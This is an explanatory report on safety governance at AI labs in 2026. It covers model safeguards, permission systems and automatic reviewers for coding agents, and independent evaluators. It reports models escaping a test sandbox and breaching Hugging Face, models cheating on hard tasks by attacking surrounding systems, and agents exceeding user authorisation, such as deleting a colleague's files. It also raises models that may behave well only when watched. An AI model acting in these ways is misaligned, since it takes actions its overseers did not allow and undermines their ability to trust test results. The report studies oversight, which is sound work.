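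Even a higher bar could have been an honest correction. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in June, when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had said it was starting conservatively and working to improve. A regulator that starts strict and relaxes as it learns would do the same. Complaints are also informative, because customers know which of their questions were harmless, though they know much less about the dangerous questions that the old safeguards had stopped.

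### OpenAI slows down Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's models were taking a test of hacking ability when some of them escaped the sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). His explanation points to a mistake about risk more than to pressure. However, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which gives any research team a reason to want less monitoring.

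Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could resume. Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra, a new model that had played no part in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

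OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company had also extended its monitoring, which now aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff were expected to stop the work if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind was false.

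The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were now good enough for a release that would at first limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

OpenAI had new evidence for going ahead. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the July incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and researchers worry that advanced models can recognise when someone is testing them, so a model that behaves well only when observed could have got the same result as Astra.

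The slowdown shows that a lab will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety. But it is weak evidence of whether safety staff could have forced a reluctant chief executive to wait, because Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly supported the pause. He could also have been under pressure to be cautious. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused.

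The effect of the break-in is also hard to separate from that of Astra's test results. OpenAI had already said in May that it treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out, and it followed that rule in August. But OpenAI had also said in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. By 18 August, it had not yet done so, although Astra might already have reached that level.

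Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own incidents that month, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests where someone had accidentally given them an internet connection. TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the company temporarily paused its external cybersecurity tests and added more containment and monitoring, but it did not slow development generally. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports Anthropic's response that its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might make a wider pause necessary.

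Anthropic was less confident than that answer suggests. In the same August report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", and wrote that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities. The two companies had different incidents and models, so OpenAI's pause doesn't prove that Anthropic should have paused too. Still, Anthropic kept to its plans after raising its risk estimate, and that decision deserves a closer look from its board.

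On 1 September, the day Anthropic announced fewer interventions, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately intended. It plans to reduce those interruptions as it adjusts the system. If it does, Astra's safeguards will have changed in the same way as Fable's, and outsiders will again need to know how many dangerous requests get through.

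### What happened to the safety staff

The people who assess these risks also have careers to think about, and several events in 2026 may have affected how safe they felt refusing. One was the disputed breakup of OpenAI's preparedness team, which had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times dated the breakup to the end of July, a few weeks after the break-in and before the company's own share sale.

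In denying the report, OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that both sides describe senior people in existing teams who are each responsible for one kind of risk. They disagree about whether that still amounts to a preparedness team.

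Who the specialists report to probably matters more than the name. If they report to a head of safety, they remain separate from the people who ship products. However, a specialist in one area may miss a danger that comes from a combination of abilities, such as hacking and self-improvement. OpenAI had also recently lost two experienced people, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, its former head of mission alignment. Their departures alone don't show that anyone had overruled them.

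In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three then wrote to the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press about new model designs and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

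The letter gives only the three employees' side, so it can't settle whether they broke OpenAI's rules. They don't say in it that OpenAI dismissed them for opposing a release. But they write that the rules on working with outsiders were changing during the investigation, and that conduct that was normal one month seemed to be grounds for dismissal the next. Approvers can act only on risks that somebody reports, and raising a concern will seem riskier to colleagues who believe this account, even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals.

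Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop its plan to give outside evaluators regular access. This proved too pessimistic, as OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, in mid-November.

Later that month, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other staff said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

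These fears concern decisions the companies had not yet made. The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. At the time, both companies were holding the models back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

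Some of the staff were debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the models would still be deployed by the company's own employees, who have research to finish and the same reasons to want more from them. Anthropic already had a model of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company had no plans to sell Model 2, which it described as one of many experimental versions. Its staff still used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic tasks. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

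## How have the permissions of AI agents widened?

A few times a year, an AI lab decides whether to release a major model. A programmer running a coding agent can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, and each one holds up a job the programmer wants finished. Anthropic and OpenAI have published data on how users answer these prompts and on what happened when a separate model answered them instead. The data let us compare approvers who want the result with approvers who don't, although most of the figures come from companies that sell the agents.

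### From a sandbox to no checks

Suppose a coding agent wants to download a library from a site it has never used. What happens next depends on how the user has set it up:

| Arrangement | What happens to the download | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox alone | The sandbox blocks it | Whoever set the sandbox's limits |
| Permission prompt | The agent waits for an answer | The user, every time |
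| Allow rule | It goes ahead if a rule covers it | The user, once, in advance |
| Automatic review | A second model approves or blocks it | Whoever wrote the second model's instructions |
| No checks | It goes ahead | Nobody |

According to OpenAI, Codex by default works freely inside its sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside. A stricter setting makes it ask before running any command that isn't on a trusted list, and a looser one stops it from asking at all. Claude Code has a similar range. In its Manual mode, the agent asks before most edits, commands and connections, while another mode lets it edit the project's files without asking. Its loosest mode, bypassPermissions, skips nearly all checks.

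Moving down the table can give the agent less freedom. Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules while automatic review is on, so a user who has a rule allowing every command that begins with "python" restricts the agent by switching to automatic review.

### Users who approve their own agents' requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. A bad plan leads to bad software, so users have a selfish reason to read the plan. A permission prompt mostly protects against harm that may never happen, and refusing it delays the job.

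Most prompts are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be about right. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. If users had been writing allow rules for their safest commands, the remaining prompts should have become riskier and the approval rate fallen. The rise is therefore some evidence that people were reading less carefully. But Anthropic may have measured the two figures differently, and the mix of people answering prompts by hand may have changed once others moved to automatic review.

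Settings files are more direct evidence of widening. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, which in practice is much the same. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule therefore allowed almost everything if these are shares of all active users, or about half did if they are shares of rule-writers.

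Allow rules stay in force until someone removes them, so the share of users who have one would grow even if people wrote new rules at a steady rate. The share who had ever turned checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which was 62%, accumulates in the same way. The share of interactive sessions that begin with checks off, which was 25%, does not.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. The data cover only accounts opened since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged roughly five a day. These heavy users may have been keen on automation from the start, so the rise may overstate how much individuals changed.

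Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that these users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more help.

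Some of the extra freedom seems to reflect learning. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If an agent gets better at its work, its user has good reason to intervene less. But success at a task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its limits, and Anthropic used Claude to judge which sessions had succeeded.

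For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely these people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, what could go wrong, and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may just be tired. A "don't ask again" button does treat approval as a settled preference, so an answer given in a hurry becomes a standing rule.

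Permissions can also outlast the task they were meant for. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which tested commercial agents by changing their settings and repeating tasks, found an example in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. When a user let it delete files in a folder, a warning implied that the permission would end when the user began a new task, but the permission still applied if the user went back to the old task.

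Users did most of this widening themselves, with about one in every hundred gaining allow rules each week. Any loosening by separate approvers has to be compared with the users' own.

### What a separate reviewer caught

OpenAI added automatic review to Codex in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents at the company. The agents carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they needed no review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody under manual approval, but with automatic review only three did. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

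OpenAI says that using a separate model takes the decision away from an agent trained to finish the task and makes the approval policy easier to test and improve. But the snapshot doesn't show how well the reviewer decided. If seven of the 720 requests were harmful, the reviewer would have approved 99% of requests whether it blocked those seven or let them through and blocked seven harmless ones.

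Anthropic tested the decisions themselves. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
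| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the reviewer caught 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, so asking these testers to check the commands it allowed would have helped very little.

The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest evidence that people approving agents' actions become more lenient with repetition. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who had reached 50 prompts by the time the dangerous one appeared may have been clicking quickly all along. Anthropic's account doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show each tester the dangerous command.

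For the second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request from the user, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

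### Testers with nothing at stake

The paid testers were working in a test environment, not their own code, so a leak or a deleted file would not have harmed them, while every refusal might have slowed them down. The 13.6% is therefore probably lower than the rate for people protecting their own projects. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, though they did not know which behaviour mattered.

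People can do much better when they understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

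Yan's study had only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, whereas a programmer halfway through a job may see a long technical command for the fiftieth time. But the unnecessary actions in the study were mostly mild, so people may have approved some because they liked the idea. For example, nearly nine in ten of those who saw every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight.

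Reducing the number of prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. In a second group, a model handled 8 of the actions itself and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the tasks. Participants blocked 53.9% of those 7. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action and blocked only about 40%. They had mostly chosen to be asked each time, and they had approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead. Yan assigned later recruits only to this group, so the comparison wasn't fully random, but the result suggests that people who ask for more control won't necessarily use it to refuse.

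Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the company acknowledged that switching to automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. As a rough illustration, if careful users caught 95% of such cases and everyone else caught 13.6%, permission prompts would catch more than the reviewer's 83% only if more than 85% of users were careful.

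The figures from real sessions have a different weakness, because users choose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses automatic review for most of his work but checks each action by hand when the agent is changing live systems. Anthropic recommends this. If many users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that can damage a live database, and they would contain more serious harm even if human and automatic reviewers were equally good. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, so users' choice of mode is less likely to be the whole explanation.

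The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones. At 6.3% and 2.4%, that would be 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones, so automatic review would look slightly worse. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the totals needed to make this comparison.

### When the reviewer doesn't know what the user meant

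Users who approve their own agent's actions know what they wanted, which gives them a big advantage over a separate reviewer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran three coding agents on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded which actions automatic reviewers approved.

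In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The benchmark's answer key permitted it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 actions that went beyond what the answer key permitted, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

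| Agent | Wrong approvals, original request | Wrong approvals, rules stated | Wrong refusals, original request | Wrong refusals, rules stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Given the original requests, the reviewers could barely distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. Newer or larger models did not fix this. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's requests to a stronger model, it wrongly approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions, while the usual model approved 77.

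These results look far worse than the 89% in Anthropic's experiment because the tests measure different things. Anthropic used plainly dangerous commands, while the benchmark used ordinary requests that were deliberately ambiguous. The samples are also small. Claude Code's reviewer was tested on only 24 forbidden actions, and it approved between 10 and 16 of them in repeated tests. Even so, a company that replaces its users' judgement with a separate reviewer loses whatever the users knew but didn't write down.

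Writing down the rules helped the agents as well as the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues ran all the tasks again with the rules stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action. The researchers took the rules from the answer key, but in practice someone has to know them and keep them up to date.

### Who sets the reviewer's strictness?

Automatic review moves the pressure from the person using the agent to the people who write the reviewer's instructions. Anthropic writes most of these for Claude Code, and customers can add trusted sites and storage, blocked actions and exceptions. Vorwerck says that teams working on core intellectual property at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, learned to adjust how permissive the reviewer was for their own work. These teams had been the most sceptical of skipping permissions, so they may well have made it stricter. But if a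 team with a deadline can loosen its own reviewer, the approver is no longer fully separate from the team.

OpenAI gives its own engineers less choice. Its internal configuration turns automatic review on and permits only modes that keep Codex inside a sandbox, so engineers annoyed by a refusal can't switch to full access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can approve one retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied. The reviewer is shown this approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

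The reviewer's instructions also contain a judgement about which harms are worth stopping. In one of Yang's runs with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the action was small or reversible. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of blocking serious or hard-to-reverse harm, but the approvals would surprise a user who thought the reviewer was enforcing their instructions.

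Anthropic has loosened some of its default rules and tightened others. Its first list of more than 20 kinds of blocked action included pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that other people build on. By November 2026, Anthropic allowed this by default, although the reviewer still checked the code. The list had by then grown to more than 40 entries, with new ones for merging a change that no person had approved and disabling a test that guards security. Some of the growth may come from splitting old rules into narrower ones. Pushing to the main branch is routine for many programmers and usually reversible, so the looser rule may be a sensible correction, but the documentation gives no reason for the change.

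How a company measures its reviewer will affect whether the rules become looser or stricter. Trębacz and colleagues list the 99.1% approval rate under "usability" and measure safety separately, by the share of invented dangerous cases that the reviewer stops. That is better than treating a high approval rate as proof of good decisions. But the approval rate is available every day from real work, while someone has to design the tests that produce the safety scores. In everyday use, OpenAI monitors how often the reviewer refuses, how much it slows the agent and how often users override it. These measures all reflect wrong refusals but may not reflect wrong approvals. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the people tuning the reviewer could improve mainly the part of its job that is easier to measure. OpenAI also has people and models attack the reviewer to look for missed dangers, which should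 help if the company takes the results as seriously as complaints about refusals.

At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one refusal. The company took this as evidence that the reviewer was working, but someone would have to examine the refused actions to know whether it was.

### How automatic review became the default

When Anthropic introduced automatic review in March 2026, it called its existing prompts "purposefully conservative" and offered the new mode as an option. Within eight months the option had become the normal way to start:

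| Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- |
| March | Anthropic offers automatic review in Claude Code as a preview, first to customers on its Team plan |
| April | OpenAI adds automatic review to Codex but keeps the user as the default reviewer |
| 14 August | Automatic review becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Anthropic begins making it the default in most Claude apps on those plans |
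| By November | It is the default on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor |

Anthropic also loosened its advice on automatic review. In March the company recommended using it only in isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important. In August it instead advised people to personally check high-stakes changes to live systems.

In between, Anthropic ran the tester study and hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the reviewer. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also missed fewer of the attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In the approver's calculation, this lowers *p*, the chance that an approved action does harm.

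Anthropic also had commercial reasons. Its customers get more work done, and Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. On plans that charge by use, an agent that runs longer brings in more money. The company that gains from fewer prompts also chose the tests and the human baseline. That doesn't make the safety results wrong, but the tester study would be more convincing if an outside group repeated it with programmers working on their own projects.

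The new default widened permissions for only some users. Those who used to run Claude Code with checks off, as in a quarter of interactive sessions, get a stricter approver if they accept the new default, while those who read every prompt carefully get a more lenient one. Judging by the approval rates, the careful readers were probably a far smaller group, so the average session may well have become safer even as agents did more without asking.

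Claude Code now makes it easier to loosen permissions than to tighten them. Prompts for shell commands can include an option to approve the command and switch to automatic review from then on, so users see the offer when they are annoyed at being interrupted. On some plans, users who deliberately chose another mode get a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Changes in the other direction are rarer. If the automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with permission prompts.

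### Amazon adds a second person

Companies sometimes take permissions back. OpenAI restricted its own agents after the July 2026 break-in, and Amazon made a smaller change after a less serious accident. In December 2025, an outage in one of the 39 regions of Amazon's cloud hit a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times, citing four employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused it. Amazon denied this and blamed an access setting. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and reports its explanation that Kiro asks before acting unless the user changes the setting.

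Both accounts could be partly true, since an agent working with an engineer's access can do whatever that access allows. If Amazon is right, the fault was an overly broad permission, like those that build up at banks when nobody reads the access reviews. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, although it described the outage as very limited and received no customer inquiries about it.

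Accounts differ on whether Amazon also tightened its approval rules. After outages on the company's shopping site in March 2026, Fortune (2026) described a reported email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to make more senior engineers sign off on changes made with AI help. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal page.

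The December rule requires a second person to agree to a decision that one engineer could previously make alone. How much it helps will depend on who that person is, which Amazon didn't specify in its statement. A teammate waiting for the same release would notice some mistakes but would have much the same reasons as the engineer to approve.

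## What keeps approvers from giving way?

Amazon's rule that a second person must review access to live systems helps only if that person can refuse without serious harm to themselves. Other remedies are meant to make refusing safer for the approver, or to limit the damage when the approver gives way.

### Permissions that expire

The simplest remedy is to have each permission expire after a fixed period unless somebody approves it again. Approvers still face the same pressure, but its effects are limited in time because forgotten permissions expire.

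Take again a company with 100 bad requests in circulation and reviewers who approve a bad request 5% of the time. If approvals are permanent, the bad ones accumulate. If every permission expires at the end of each round and reviewers judge it afresh, about five are in force at any time, however long the process runs. Pressure that doubles the error rate raises that number to ten, where it stays:

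| Bad requests in force, out of 100 | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent approvals, 5% error | 40 | 64 |
| Permanent approvals, 10% error | 65 | 88 |
| Expiry and fresh review, 5% error | 5 | 5 |
| Expiry and fresh review, 10% error | 10 | 10 |

It is hard to get reviewers to judge afresh, because a reviewer who sees that a colleague approved something last time will tend to renew it. If reviewers renew 95% of the bad permissions already in force, the share of bad requests in force levels off at the 50% calculated earlier, ten times the share with fresh review.

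A company can make renewals less automatic by giving them to a different reviewer, or by asking the applicant to show that someone has used the permission since the last review. Asking again can work, as it did at the bank whose employees gave up 15% of their access. But that was a thorough review of access that had built up over years, and a routine quarterly review might get less attention.

Reviews also take time. If a company has 1,000 permissions and spends half an hour on each every quarter, it needs 2,000 hours a year, or about one full-time employee. If it doesn't hire that person, the existing reviewers have to hurry and may approve more, as patent examiners did when they had less time. So it makes sense to review dangerous permissions often and minor ones rarely.

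An expiry date can even add pressure. If the warehouse supplier's connection closes at midnight on 30 June, the engineer who reviews it that afternoon faces a deadline and an anxious manager. Reviewing it a month earlier would leave time to find another solution if the engineer refused.

Fixed terms for approvers themselves, such as the one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, are riskier because they give approvers a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment.

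### Boeing's in-house certifiers

A company can also protect approvers by giving people who want approvals no control over the approvers' pay or careers. American lawmakers have tried to do part of this in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays the certifiers who check the aircraft it wants to sell.

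After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators for the House transportation committee obtained a survey that Boeing had run among its certifiers in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey shows that many approvers thought they could face consequences for refusing, though not how often the pressure changed a decision.

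Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing had been choosing its own certifiers, but the act required the FAA to approve each one and assign them advisers from its own staff. Supervisors who interfere with a certifier's work can now face civil penalties. Interference includes harassment, threats, and giving a certifier other duties that conflict with certification.

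These penalties fall on managers who apply pressure, not on certifiers who make honest mistakes. This is sensible because penalizing certifiers only for wrong approvals could make them too strict, as in Leaver's model.

The law did not end the problem. In 2021, the FAA surveyed 32 of Boeing's certifiers, and about a third reported pressure or other obstacles to acting independently, though the sample was small and the law was only months old. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the certifiers' management had given managers fewer chances to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still do so through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

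The act left Boeing in charge of its certifiers' pay, so pay was unsurprisingly one of the remaining problems. An AI lab could let a head of safety set its safety reviewers' salaries, with no input from product managers. But the head of safety reports to a chief executive who also wants launches, and reviewers who own company shares gain from a successful release whoever their boss is.

### A budget for failure

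Software companies have a remedy for a very similar conflict. Developers want to release new features, while the engineers who keep a service running know that each release might break it. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how the company tried to replace this argument with a number, the error budget.

The two groups first agree on a target, for example that the service should work 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is the budget. Developers may release new features while some of the budget is left. Once outages have used it up, all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes stop until the service is back within its target.

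An engineer who stops a release under this rule doesn't have to win an argument or seem difficult, because everyone agreed to the limit in advance. Developers also become more careful, since an outage this week may delay the feature they want to launch next week. They therefore bear part of the harm from a wrong approval, which otherwise falls mostly on the people whose service breaks.

The evidence for error budgets comes mostly from companies describing their own practice, so it is hard to say how well error budgets hold up under pressure. Under Google's published example of an error budget policy, the two sides can take a disagreement to the chief technology officer, who can still decide that a launch is too important to stop.

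An error budget limits harm, whereas Meta's revenue guardrail limited how much revenue the team that vets advertisers could cost the company. The difference matters most when a danger grows. Suppose a platform gets 1,200 scam ads a month, its reviewers can recognise all of them, and blocking one costs $100 in revenue. If the reviewers may cost the company at most $100,000 a month, they can block 1,000 ads, and 200 get through. If the number of scam ads doubles, they can still block only 1,000, so 1,400 get through, seven times as many. If the limit were instead 200 scam ads getting through, the reviewers would have to block 2,200, and the company would lose $220,000 in revenue.

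For coding agents, a budget could limit the number of times an agent goes beyond what its user authorised. But unlike an outage, which is obvious within minutes, a data leak may stay hidden for months, so the company would have to check samples to find failures. If it tolerates one wrong approval in 1,000 and the true rate is twice that, an audit of 500 approvals has about a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is within the limit, auditors would have to check about 3,000 approvals and find no mistakes.

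A large company could do that every month because its agents take so many actions, but a lab that releases a few major models a year could not. Nor could the lab set an acceptable monthly number of biological attacks. Error budgets suit harms that are frequent, small and quick to find. Whoever counts the failures is also tempted to leave out borderline ones.

### Outsiders inside the labs

One way to counter that temptation is to let outsiders examine the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same.

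Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can remove kinds of sensitive information that it defined in advance, but it also decides whether a given passage qualifies.

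METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. That is a loss because, by METR's account, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

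The report still raised concern about how close the leading labs are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Published outside assessments can thus make complaints about wrong approvals more likely, which helps correct an imbalance, since customers already complain about wrong refusals.

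OpenAI chose a narrower arrangement, in which each assessor has an agreed subject. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

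Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says that its access is not "employee-like". It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
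| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the subject |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may not report results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within agreed categories | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affected their conclusions |
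| Power to block a release | None | None, though Transluce can take concerns to a board committee |

The timing of publication also matters. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants a chance to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but a long delay could keep the public from learning about a problem until after the launch it might have affected.

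The limits on talking to staff are more worrying. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

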